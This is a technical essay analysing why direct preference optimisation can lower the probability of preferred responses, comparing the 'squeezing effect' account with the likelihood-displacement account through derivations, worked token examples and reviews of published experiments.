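$a$ is $\sigma(m)$, the logistic function of the DPO margin, so it grows as the model separates the chosen response from the rejected one. Every token in the pair shares the same $a$, because the derivation in the paper's appendix computes it from the log-probabilities of both complete responses, although the main text describes it as a value for a single token. The weight $\beta(1-a)$ equals the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ in the DPO gradient.

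With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05. If training on other pairs narrows this pair's gap in log-probability by 20, $a$ falls to 0.12 and the weight rises to 0.088. If the gap widens by 50, $a$ rises to 0.993 and the weight drops to 0.0007, about 1/75 of its starting value. The push weakens because the loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, flattens out as $m$ grows, so separating the pair further barely reduces it. In SLiC, a related method, the contrastive push instead stays at full strength until the gap in log-probability reaches a set size, and then stops.

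The two gaps can differ in size even though they share a weight. As in a single context, the gap on a chosen token closes as the model learns it, while the gap on a rejected token stays large however unlikely that token becomes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* therefore attributes the squeezing effect to the lack of any control over the rejected response's gap term, rather than to a flaw in preference optimisation itself.

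### What the formula takes for granted

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats log-probabilities as changing linearly over the step, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate. In the kitchen example it predicts a rise of 0.65 in the log-probability of "blue", but the actual rise is 0.57. With a step one tenth as large, the error is about a hundred times smaller. Ren accepts that the neglected terms can matter over a long training run but argues that the first-order part dominates for one step or a few. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Common optimisers such as Adam carry momentum from earlier steps, and the thesis leaves that case for future work.

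Adding up the effects of many steps requires a second assumption. The gradients in $K$ depend on the parameters, so the kernel changes as the model trains, and two responses that strongly influence each other in the first epoch might not do so in the fifth. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one trained example on different observed examples stays roughly stable. Ren says this could mean that the ranking of those influences is stable. This assumption is weaker than the one in much of the theory of very wide networks, where the kernel itself stays almost constant throughout training.

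"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" tests the assumption directly on MNIST. The experiment used 200 images, 20 of each digit, and computed the kernel for each pair of images at every epoch, which gave 40,000 matrices of 10 by 10 each time. The norms of these matrices were then averaged by digit. The first 30 or so of the 1,000 epochs were messy. After that the norms still changed a lot, but for each trained digit the ranking of the other digits stayed relatively stable. The kernel also changed much less late in training, a phase the paper treats as similar to fine-tuning.

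The same calculation is too expensive for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the kernel for a single pair of positions has 2.5 billion entries, and two responses of 100 tokens have 10,000 such pairs. Ren and Sutherland therefore used a bound. The norm of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their norms, so the three-term formula implies

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta \log \pi \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2\, \lVert G \rVert^2} \le \eta^2 \lVert K \rVert^2$$

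Everything on the left can be computed from the model's probabilities. A norm has no sign, so they also recorded the average change in log-probability over the vocabulary and all positions to see whether an influence was upward or downward. They tracked both measures for a dozen kinds of response under DPO and under five versions of SFT, each with a different kind of training response. They report that both measures were relatively stable in all six settings.

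This is much weaker evidence than the MNIST test. A lower bound can stay flat while the kernel's norm changes above it, and one response can have a higher lower bound than another without having a larger kernel. The bound is also close to a restatement of the observed changes. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the squared norm of $A$ is $V - 2 + V\sum_j p_j^2$, which can vary by at most a factor of two, from $V-1$ to $2V-2$. So the left side is roughly the squared change in log-probability divided by the squared size of the gap. If it is stable, influence per unit of gap is stable, which is useful to know but is partly what the kernel was supposed to explain. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses the same assumption in its proofs and says that Ren and Sutherland validated it for language models, which overstates what the bound can show.

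Other work on the kernel gives the assumption some support. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but that its direction stays remarkably stable. If a kernel mostly grows or shrinks as a whole, the ratios between its entries stay the same, and so does the ranking of influences. The paper studies adapting models to specialised fields, so it supports the assumption better for SFT than for a long DPO run with strong negative gradients. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier kernel studies for only hypothesising that a fine-tuned model stays close to its starting point, and for never measuring how closely training follows the linear approximation.

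### What happens to other responses during SFT

Ren and Sutherland also tested the framework's predictions. They ran SFT on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared several other kinds of response and measured the average log-probability of each kind after every 25 updates. Some were close to the trained response, such as the rejected response to the same prompt and two rewordings by ChatGPT, one that kept the meaning and one that kept the format. Others were fluent but unrelated, such as a random English sentence or a preferred answer to a question from the test set. The rest were scrambled text, such as the words of the trained response in random order.

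The trained responses became steadily more likely. The fluent responses, related or not, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Answers to other training questions are an exception, because SFT also raises them directly under their own prompts. The paper's explanation is that learning the trained response also raises the probability of similar text through the kernel, but this effect weakens as the prediction gap closes. Because probabilities must sum to one, there is also downward pressure on other responses, which eventually outweighs the upward effect. The random sentences started to fall earlier than the test-set answers. This fits the explanation, since most test-set answers were dialogue replies like the trained responses and should have been raised more strongly.

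The probability of scrambled text fell throughout fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland had expected this because they assumed that the kernel between natural and scrambled text would be very small, leaving only the downward pressure. Their explanation doesn't quite work, because if the kernel were zero, the three-term formula would predict no change at all, downward or upward. Their measurements also indicate that the kernel was large, since its lower bound was high for scrambled text, especially late in fine-tuning.

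Competition between whole responses can't explain the fall either. The trained responses reached an average log-probability of −90. A response at that level has a probability of about $10^{-39}$, so its gain takes almost nothing from the others. The competition must happen token by token. SFT probably raises the logits of words that continue a sentence sensibly, in many contexts at once, and the normalisation in $A$ then lowers the probabilities of words that don't. That requires a substantial kernel between fluent and scrambled text, as the bound indicates.

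A different comparison gives better evidence that similarity matters. The baseline was the model's own response from before fine-tuning, which became less likely as training went on. During training on the chosen responses, the probability of ChatGPT's rewordings of those responses fell more slowly than the baseline's, while the probability of rewordings of the rejected responses fell about as fast. Training a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on the rejected responses instead reversed the pattern. The two runs differ only in which responses the model was trained on, so general changes in its style or confidence can't easily explain the reversal.

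The kernel's measure of similarity doesn't always match human judgement. On MNIST it mostly did, but in the language models all text by ChatGPT counted as similar, whatever its topic. Training on a ChatGPT rewording influenced other ChatGPT text more than it influenced the original response with the same meaning. During SFT, rewordings that kept a response's format also tended to be more likely than those that kept its meaning. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt and often share a style, so an update on either is likely to change the probability of the other.

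## Whether the gradient on the preferred response cancels the squeezing

Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect for a negative gradient on its own, but DPO always pairs it with an equally weighted positive gradient on the chosen response. If the positive gradient cancels the squeezing, the effect can't explain why chosen responses become less likely. They acknowledge that the effect can become more complicated when both gradients act on responses of many tokens, and they left a detailed analysis to future work.

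### How the two pushes cancel

The argument for cancellation makes three assumptions. The model predicts the chosen and the rejected token in the same context, the two gradients have equal weight, and training changes only the output matrix. The positive gradient on the chosen token $y^+$ then changes the logits by $s(e_{y^+} - p)$, and the negative gradient on the rejected token $y^-$ changes them by $-s(e_{y^-} - p)$. Adding the two gives

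$$\Delta z = s\,(e_{y^+} - p) - s\,(e_{y^-} - p) = s\,(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

The probabilities $p$ cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises by $s$, the rejected token's logit falls by $s$, and all other logits stay the same. The ratio between the probabilities of any two other tokens therefore stays fixed, whereas squeezing depends on the logits of likely tokens in this group rising more than those of unlikely ones.

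In the colour example, the model gives "blue" 0.90, "green" 0.06, "red" 0.03 and "beige" 0.01. Raising "green" and lowering "beige" with $s = 1$ changes these to about 0.821, 0.149, 0.027 and 0.003. "Blue" stays 30 times as likely as "red", whereas penalising "beige" alone would make it 72 times as likely. The paired update also lowers the probability of "blue", although a negative gradient by itself always raises the top token's probability.

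For a small step, the chosen token's log-probability changes by $s(1 - p_{y^+} + p_{y^-})$, which can't be negative. The log-probability of every token that is neither chosen nor rejected changes by the same amount, $s(p_{y^-} - p_{y^+})$, so these tokens all fall if the chosen token is likelier than the rejected one and all rise if it is less likely.

The distribution can become more concentrated even when the gradient on the preferred response cancels the squeezing. If the chosen token is "blue" and the rejected one is "beige", the paired step gives probabilities of 0.963, 0.024, 0.012 and 0.001, which is close to the result of penalising "beige" alone. Here the upward push on "blue" causes the concentration. More peaked predictions during DPO are therefore not enough to show that the squeezing effect is occurring.

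DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, but some of its variants don't. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. If the rejected response is half as long as the chosen one, each of its tokens has twice the weight of a chosen token, and the chosen response's gradient cancels only half of the rise that the negative gradient causes in the other tokens' logits. DPOP gives extra weight to a chosen response that has fallen below its starting probability. The chosen response's gradient then outweighs the negative one, and the net effect is to lower the other tokens' logits, those of likely tokens most, which works against squeezing.

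The objection also affects how to read the logistic-regression simulations. According to Mouiche and Bahi, even in this simple model, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall when an unlikely class gets a negative gradient. That can happen only if the chosen class gets no gradient of its own.

### The objection and the rival account

Razin and colleagues call the fall in the chosen responses' probability "likelihood displacement". They prove that it can't happen at any point in training on a single prompt with one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. Their proof treats training as a continuous series of tiny steps, but the result also holds for large steps in this setting, because the chosen token's logit rises by more than any other token's.

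In an appendix on earlier explanations, they use this proof against the squeezing account. They point out that Ren and Sutherland analysed a linear model with one-token responses, and that the positive gradient counteracts the squeezing in this model. They conclude that the effect "does not fully capture why likelihood displacement occurs" and that an explanation has to consider how hidden embeddings change during training. This conclusion does not rule out squeezing in DPO, and it leaves open what happens when the chosen and rejected tokens have different contexts.

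Razin and colleagues base their own explanation on how training also moves the hidden embedding. A DPO step on two single tokens moves it along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' rows in the output matrix, which raises the logit of any token whose row points in that direction. If the two rows are similar, much of what they share cancels, and what remains may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning or even point towards its opposite. For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. The more those of the rejected response align with those of the chosen one, the more the negative gradient tends to lower the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues measure this for each preference pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which is the dot product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings minus the squared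 norm of the chosen response's sum. A high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability.

A training step can favour the opposite of the chosen token, as a small example shows. Suppose the output matrix's rows for "No" and "Never" differ in only one direction, along which "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the positive direction. A move of one unit raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. If the three probabilities started at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end at about 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. "No" is now much further ahead of "Never", which lowers the loss, but most of the probability "No" lost has gone to "Yes". The example leaves out the change in the output matrix, which would push "No" back up. Displacement happens when the embedding's movement outweighs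 that push.

The probabilities $p$ cancel in this account too. The loss still acts directly on only the chosen and rejected logits, but the other logits move because the tokens share a hidden embedding. The kernel spreads a change in one logit to the others according to the similarity of their rows, so the distance another token's logit moves does not depend on that token's current probability. This mechanism differs from squeezing, although both can make a chosen response less likely.

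Experiments with one-token answers support the rival account. Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. They ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts. The tokens that gained notable probability included variants such as lower-case "yes", so the meaning of the answer hardly changed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and forms of "Yes" became more likely. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every reported case, and Razin and colleagues found similar results in models that had skipped SFT.

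Squeezing can't explain these falls. The chosen token was the top token at the start, with almost all the probability, so a negative gradient on any other token would have made it more likely. The chosen and rejected tokens also share their whole context, so their pushes cancel as the objection describes.

### When the two contexts differ

In his 2025 thesis, Ren agrees that the squeezing effect cancels when both tokens follow the same context. He reads the appendix as saying that a one-step analysis misses interactions that build up over many steps. The appendix makes a slightly different argument, about moving hidden embeddings. Extra steps on the same one-token pair wouldn't change the result, since the proof covers the whole of training. Ren's stronger reply is that two real responses soon stop sharing a context.

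In Ren's example, the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". Both start with "I", so the gradients on that token cancel completely. "Think" and "don't" also follow the same context, so the probabilities cancel and only two logits move, with "think" pushed up and "don't" pushed down. Ren says the gradients can fully cancel only at the first token, but the shared context lasts through the second. From the third token on, one response follows "I think" and the other follows "I don't", so the positive and negative gradients act on different next-token distributions.

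The amount of cancellation that remains depends on the overlap between the contexts, measured as the dot product of their hidden embeddings divided by the squared length of one of them. Suppose two contexts have the same colour probabilities and embeddings of equal length. The rejected response has "beige" in one context, and the chosen response has "green" in the other. The table shows the distribution in the rejected response's context after one paired step with $s = 1$.

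| Overlap between the contexts | blue | green | red | beige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (same context) | 0.821 | 0.149 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Half | 0.912 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| None | 0.957 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

With half the overlap, "red" loses about a third of its probability, compared with less than a tenth when the contexts coincide, and "blue" gains slightly instead of losing. Ren's reply is therefore algebraically correct, and squeezing can still occur in a paired update.

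But the chosen response becomes less likely only if this squeezing reaches its own tokens and outweighs their own positive gradients. Razin and colleagues derive a coefficient for the effect of one rejected token on one chosen token. If the chosen token $i$ has distribution $p$ in its context and the rejected token $j$ has distribution $q$ in its own, the coefficient is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[i = j] - q_i - p_j + \sum_k p_k q_k$$

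where the first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $\alpha$ by the dot product of the hidden embeddings gives the downward push on the chosen token's log-probability. When $p$ and $q$ are equal and the tokens differ, this is the earlier rule for bystander tokens with its sign reversed. A positive $\alpha$ between different tokens therefore means that the chosen token is one of those being squeezed.

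In the colour example, $\alpha$ is 0.74, and the positive gradient on "green" raises its log-probability by about $1.69s$ in its own context. One rejected token at half overlap lowers it by only about $0.37s$, so it would take five to push "green" down overall if no other chosen token raised it. A long response could contain that many, but the other tokens of the chosen response usually do raise it. Squeezing also spreads well only between contexts in which the model expects similar words. The overlap of the two distributions, $\sum_k p_k q_k$, shrinks towards zero when the contexts favour different words, as most pairs of positions in ordinary text probably do.

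This formula shows that the two accounts are closer than they appear in the exchange. The rejected response's embeddings influence a long chosen response through changes to the output matrix, so this influence would exist even if the hidden embeddings never moved. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, and set them all to one when they built the CHES score. Two positions rarely hold the same token, so many of those positive values must come from overlapping distributions. For long responses, the CHES score therefore partly measures how far squeezing can spread. Ren and Sutherland had said that Razin and colleagues' conclusions "align with ours well", which is more accurate for long responses than for single tokens.

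### The 16-token experiment

Ren adds that positive and negative gradients accumulate differently. Many continuations of a prompt can be acceptable, so positive updates raise the probability of different tokens in different examples, which flattens the distribution. Negative updates may also penalise different tokens, but each one adds probability to whichever token is currently most likely.

To test this, Ren trained a small model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicts each token from the previous one alone. Each token has a fixed random feature vector, and training changes only the output matrix. He drew a positive and a negative sequence of equal length, choosing every token at random from the vocabulary, and compared the model's 16 next-token distributions before and after training. The distributions became flatter with positive updates alone, but noticeably more peaked with positive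 and negative updates of equal size, although in that case the most likely token sometimes changed.

The experiment shows that pairing equal positive and negative updates doesn't keep a distribution balanced, but it is weaker evidence that squeezing causes the imbalance. Random pairs would make the distribution more peaked even if the pushes cancelled perfectly. If both sequences always shared a context, each pair would raise one random logit by $s$ and lower another by $s$, and nothing would pull the logits back together. After 100 such pairs with $s = 1$, the logits' standard deviation would be about 3.4, and a token one standard deviation above the mean would be about 30 times as likely as one at the mean. Positive updates alone don't cause this drift, because the push on a token weakens as the token becomes more likely. Running the same model with shared contexts would show how much of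 the peaking comes from squeezing and how much from drift.

The small model also differs from a language model in ways that affect cancellation. Each of its contexts is one of only 16 tokens, so the positive and negative sequences repeatedly share contexts, where their gradients can cancel. Long contexts in real text almost never repeat exactly. However, the small model's random feature vectors often overlap little or point in opposing directions, whereas Razin and colleagues found that over 99 per cent of the dot products between the hidden embeddings of Llama-3-8B's chosen and rejected responses were positive. This greater overlap strengthens cancellation in the real model, but it also gives squeezing more ways to spread. Because the small model's features are frozen and its sequences are random, the experiment excludes both the movement of hidden embeddings and any similarity between the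 responses in a pair. It can show that another mechanism is possible, but not how much that mechanism contributes when both operate.

### Evidence from longer responses

Razin and colleagues tested their account on ordinary preference data by sorting pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score and running DPO on groups of 512. The probability of the chosen responses fell most in the groups with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. Neither the edit distance between the responses nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted this. The result is good evidence that the CHES score predicts these changes, but it doesn't show which mechanism causes them. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, which also supplies more negative gradients for the chosen one to offset, so the squeezing account would predict much the same ranking.

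Their experiment on refusals is harder to explain by squeezing. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and trained it to prefer refusals. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. When they instead used responses from various other models, labelled by people, the chosen responses became more likely and the problem disappeared. If unlikely rejected tokens were the main cause, the models' own samples should have done less harm than the responses from other models. The two datasets probably also differed in how similar their pairs were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the responses' source, but it suggests that similarity mattered more than source here.

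*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that spillover between the examples in a batch may also cause displacement. In that paper, one step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, with a negligible effect on unrelated responses. Ren's thesis similarly argues that the many rejected responses in other examples together squeeze the chosen one. But each of those examples also has a chosen response. With one-token responses, the probabilities cancel within each pair before the update affects any other prompt, so Ren's explanation again depends on responses whose contexts diverge.

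*ECHO* (2026) traces a collapse in the model's vocabulary during preference training to an offset that builds up in the final hidden state and is shared across contexts. Adding a loss term that raises the chosen response's log-probability didn't prevent the collapse, which suggests that too weak a positive gradient wasn't the whole problem. The finding supports the claim that changes in the hidden state matter, but a shared offset is a different cause from the similarity of two responses.

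*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes its results as consistent with squeezing. The implicit reward, which is the scaled change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model, reached −14.2 for the rejected responses and stayed between −0.072 and 0.052 for the chosen ones. These values don't show where the lost probability went. The loss also included an SFT term that held up the probability of the chosen responses, and the paper states that it did not test whether that probability would fall without the term.

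Other papers cite the two explanations without separating them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists squeezing alongside similar responses, the effects of SFT and limited model capacity, and suggests that similar pairs might contribute more than others. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. This merges a proposed cause with its supposed effect, so a method that keeps chosen responses likely would seem to confirm the squeezing explanation whatever the real cause.

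A more direct test would be to run DPO on a full language model with every layer frozen except the output matrix. The hidden embeddings couldn't change, which would remove the mechanism behind the "Yes" and "No" results, but the contexts of long responses would still diverge. Any remaining fall in the chosen responses' probability would have to come from influence between contexts, and the coefficients $\alpha$ would show how much of that influence came from overlapping distributions and how much from repeated tokens.

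## Why off-policy preference data squeezes more, and what training runs show

Squeezing is worst when training penalises tokens that already have low probability under the model. Ren and Sutherland expect off-policy preference data to contain many such tokens, because a person or another model wrote the responses, and their wording may differ from what the model in training would produce. If this is right, the same DPO loss should cause more squeezing on a public dataset than on responses that the model has just written.

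### The average push from rejected tokens

A penalty on token $y$ changes the logits by $s(p - e_y)$. Different rejected responses can continue the same context with different tokens. Let $q_i$ be the share of them that continue with token $i$. The average of $e_y$ over these responses is $q$, so the average change in the logits is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\Delta z] = s\,(p - q)$$

A token's logit rises if the token is more probable under the model than in the rejected responses, and falls if it is less probable. The change grows with the gap between the two distributions. It is zero when $q = p$, as happens when the rejected tokens are random samples from the model itself.

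For each of four sources of rejected words in the colour example, the table shows the average push on each logit and the probability of "blue" after one step with $s = 1$.

| Rejected words (blue, green, red, beige) | blue | green | red | beige | Probability of "blue" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model writes: 90, 6, 3, 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| A little more varied: 70, 15, 10, 5% | +0.20 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.922 |
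| Much more varied: 30, 30, 20, 20% | +0.60 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.953 |
| Always "beige" | +0.90 | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.99 | 0.957 |

In the third case, "blue" is one of the most common rejected words, yet it gains probability because the model's probability for it is even higher than its share of the rejected words.

The direction of the gap between $q$ and $p$ matters as well as its size. If every rejected response contained "blue", $q$ would be more concentrated than $p$, and the push would lower the probability of "blue" and flatten the distribution. That push would be weak, because a peaked model already gives its top token most of the probability, so $q$ can't exceed $p$ by much there. But $q$ can be far below $p$ at the top token, and then the push is strong and makes the distribution more peaked.

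A judge picks each rejected response as the worse of two, so rejected responses aren't random samples even when the model wrote them. In that case, the chosen and rejected tokens together still average to $p$ in a context that both responses share. The vector $p - q$ then points from the rejected tokens towards the chosen ones, so the remaining push reflects the judge's preference. When the responses come from another source, $p - q$ also includes the differences in style and vocabulary between that source and the model.

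The formula describes only the rejected response's part of a DPO update. Where the two responses share a context, the chosen response's part cancels $p$, so a mismatch between the data and the model matters only after the responses diverge.

### How SFT and DPO widen the gap

SFT on text with token distribution $q$ moves the logits by $s(q - p)$ on average, the exact opposite of the push above. This push shrinks as the model gets closer to $q$, whereas the push from a negative gradient grows because it moves the model away from $q$. In the third row of the table, the push on "blue" is 0.60 at the first step, 0.65 at the second and 0.68 at the third. It can't exceed 0.70, because the probability of "blue" can't exceed 1.

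The same feedback affects a fixed set of responses that the model sampled before training. They match the model at first, but once an update has moved the model away from them, each further penalty tends to move it further away.

Ren and Sutherland describe two conditions that make squeezing worse. The first is a long SFT stage before DPO. SFT trains the model on one next token in each context, and repeating the examples for several epochs concentrates the model's predictions on those tokens. They measured this concentration during SFT and found that it increased fastest in the contexts of the trained responses.

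Suppose the four colours had probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 before SFT, which changed them to the example's 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A small penalty on "beige" would have lowered the log-probability of "green" by $0.14s$ before SFT, but lowers it by $0.74s$ afterwards. About two thirds of the difference comes from the distribution becoming more concentrated, and most of the rest from "green" becoming less likely.

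SFT also changed the probability of the rejected responses, which rose early in the runs and fell later. So a short SFT stage may make the rejected tokens more probable, while a long one undoes this and also makes the model's distribution more peaked.

DPO creates the second condition by making the rejected responses less likely during training. Ren argues that their very low probabilities late in training amplify the squeezing. The gain-or-lose rule supports this only up to a point, because once a token is already unlikely, lowering its probability further hardly increases the squeezing per step. After that, the damage grows mainly because the penalties continue and the distribution becomes more peaked.

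DPO's weight on each pair, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, should limit this because it shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* argues that it shrinks too late, pointing to pairs with $\sigma(m)$ between about 0.8 and 0.99, where the rejected response can already be very unlikely. The weight is still 40 per cent of its starting value when $\sigma(m)$ is 0.8, and falls to 2 per cent at 0.99.

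### Whether rejected tokens are in fact unlikely

The argument assumes that off-policy responses contain tokens the model finds unlikely. Ren and Sutherland consider this probable but do not measure it token by token. Their figures for whole responses don't establish it and at first sight suggest the opposite.

One type of response they tracked was the answer the model gave before fine-tuning, which is on-policy when training starts. In their plots of SFT on Anthropic-HH, which cover five models, the average log-probability of this answer is roughly between −120 and −150, while that of the rejected responses is roughly between −85 and −120. The rejected responses, which the model didn't write, were therefore more likely as whole responses than the model's own.

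Length probably explains much of this, since longer responses score lower. In the one example the paper prints in full, someone asks how to remove cigarette smell from a room. The model's own answer is three long sentences, while the rejected answer is a single short sentence.

Dividing by length would make the comparison fairer, but it still wouldn't isolate the mismatch. In a given context, the expected log-probability of a token from the model's own distribution is $-H(p)$, where $H$ is the entropy. For a token from another source it is

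$$\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term depends on how varied the source is, and only the second depends on how much the source differs from the model. A source that differs from the model but writes in stock phrases can therefore score higher than the model's own samples.

An average can also hide a few very unlikely tokens among many likely ones. A rejected response might have 90 tokens at probability 0.8 and ten at 0.01. Natural text may well look like this, because under teacher forcing the model receives each unexpected word as context and may then predict the following words well. If the likely tokens are the top ones in their contexts and the rest of each distribution is thinly spread, a penalty on an unlikely token moves the logits about six times as far as a penalty on a likely one. Most of the squeezing would then come from the few places where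 the writer chose a word that the model wouldn't have.

The average push gives a more exact test. Subtracting the probability-weighted average logit change, as the softmax requires, gives the change in log-probability for a small step:

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\Big(p_i - q_i - \Big[\sum_j p_j^2 - \sum_j p_j q_j\Big]\Big)$$

The first sum in the brackets is the average probability of the tokens the model samples, and the second is the average probability of the rejected tokens. A token that the rejected responses never use has $q_i = 0$, and it loses probability if $p_i$ is below the first average minus the second. In the third row of the colour table the averages are 0.81 and 0.30, so any unused word with a probability below about 0.52 would lose probability.

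One could test the premise by calculating both averages in the contexts of the rejected responses before DPO starts. If the averages are nearly equal, the data can't cause much squeezing on average, however low the responses' total log-probabilities are.

Mouiche and Bahi come closest to such a measurement, because they needed a rule for recognising rejected responses that had become unlikely. One version of the rule checks whether the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities is below 0.10. Another checks whether their 10th percentile is below 0.005. They report that the rule was active about 20 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. This suggests that very unlikely rejected tokens are common but far from universal. However, training lowers these probabilities, so the figures are an imperfect guide to how unlikely the rejected tokens were at the start.

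### Fourteen kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland ran full DPO training on Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used the same examples as in their SFT runs, 5,000 each from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback.

No experiment can follow every possible response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of only 20 tokens. "Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" therefore uses up to 14 kinds of response to each of 500 training prompts, which it calls the probing dataset.

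Nine of the 14 responses are plausible answers to the prompt. Three of these are the model's answer from before fine-tuning, the chosen response and the rejected response. The other six are variants, three of the chosen response and three of the rejected one. In each set of three, the model wrote one variant before fine-tuning, after seeing the original as a reference answer. ChatGPT wrote the other two, one with instructions to keep the meaning but change the words, and one with instructions to keep the format but change the meaning as much as possible.

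The remaining five, which they had also tracked during SFT, are texts that don't answer the prompt. Three are fluent English and two are scrambled words. A second probing dataset used test prompts, so they could compare responses the model had trained on with ones it had never seen.

During DPO on Anthropic-HH, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, and the margin between them kept growing. The rates at which they fell match the DPO gradient, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down but doesn't push directly on rewordings of either. The chosen response fell more slowly than ChatGPT's rewordings of it, and the rejected response fell faster than its rewordings. Rewordings of the chosen response also fell more slowly than those of the rejected response, although neither appeared in training.

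The paper's appendix, which covers several models, says that the chosen responses became more likely early in DPO, as its gradient suggests, and then less likely. This corrects the statement that none of the tracked responses became more likely. The pattern fits an effect that builds up as the rejected responses become less likely, but it also fits any other side effect that accumulates over a long run.

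The two pushes explain the order of the curves better than they explain why all the curves fall. Random sentences and scrambled words have little in common with either response in a pair, but their curves also fell, and much faster than they did during SFT. Ren treats the scrambled text as the best indicator of a general downward pressure because it resembles nothing in the training data.

Ren and Sutherland also averaged the change in log-probability over all tokens in the vocabulary, at every position of each kind of response. Under DPO this average was clearly negative for almost every kind, so the typical token was losing probability. The average was slightly positive only in the contexts of the chosen responses. These are the contexts where DPO applies its positive gradient, and a positive gradient on an unlikely token reverses squeezing: it lowers the logits of likely tokens most, which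 raises the probability of the other unlikely tokens.

### Where the lost probability went

To find out what was gaining, Ren and Sutherland measured the argmax log-likelihood. At each position of the chosen response, they gave the model the prompt and the preceding tokens of that response, found the likeliest next token and recorded its log-probability. They then added up the results:

$$\sum_l \max_i \log \pi(i \mid x, y^+_{<l})$$

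This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, although no term in the DPO loss refers to the top tokens as such. SFT, which trains directly on the chosen tokens, raised their sum by less, from −130 to −90.

The change is large even per token. If the response had 100 tokens, the geometric mean of the top tokens' probabilities would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

Ren and Sutherland also tracked the total probability left for all the other tokens. Both this total and the top token's share changed faster under DPO than under SFT. However, part of the total's curve is a linear extrapolation, because the values became too small for the computer to represent.

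The argmax measurement is direct evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but less direct evidence that squeezing was the cause. In many contexts the chosen token may already be the top token, and then the positive gradient raises its probability without any squeezing. The chosen response as a whole could still become less likely, if its less predictable tokens lose more than the predictable ones gain.

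Ren's thesis includes a measurement that this explanation can't fully account for. He repeated the calculation using scrambled words, instead of the chosen response, as the preceding text. The argmax log-likelihood still rose, although DPO never applied a positive gradient in those contexts. Concentration had spread well beyond the training responses, as squeezing predicts when contexts share features. But a general increase in the scale of the logits would also raise the top token's probability everywhere, and this measurement can't distinguish that from squeezing.

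The sequence of top tokens takes the model's most likely token at each position, given the chosen response up to that point, so it isn't text that the model would write. If the chosen response begins "I think" and the model prefers "I don't", the sum counts "don't" at the second position but then continues from "I think". Ren and Sutherland at first describe the sequence as the result of greedy decoding, which means always writing the most likely token and continuing from it. Ren makes clear that it isn't, and that the sequence need not be grammatical. The top token at a position can also change during training, and the sum always uses the current one, so it doesn't show that the tokens that were most likely before DPO are the ones that gained probability.

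### SFT for 0, 1 and 10 epochs

If a more peaked model squeezes more, a longer SFT stage should make the fall during DPO steeper. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Anthropic-HH by running DPO after no SFT, after one epoch and after ten. SFT and DPO both used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so a higher learning rate in DPO can't explain a change in speed between the two stages.

In the two runs that included SFT, most responses began to fall much faster as soon as DPO started. They fell faster after ten epochs of SFT than after one. The curves kept the same order as in the other DPO runs, with rewordings of the rejected responses falling faster than rewordings of the chosen ones.

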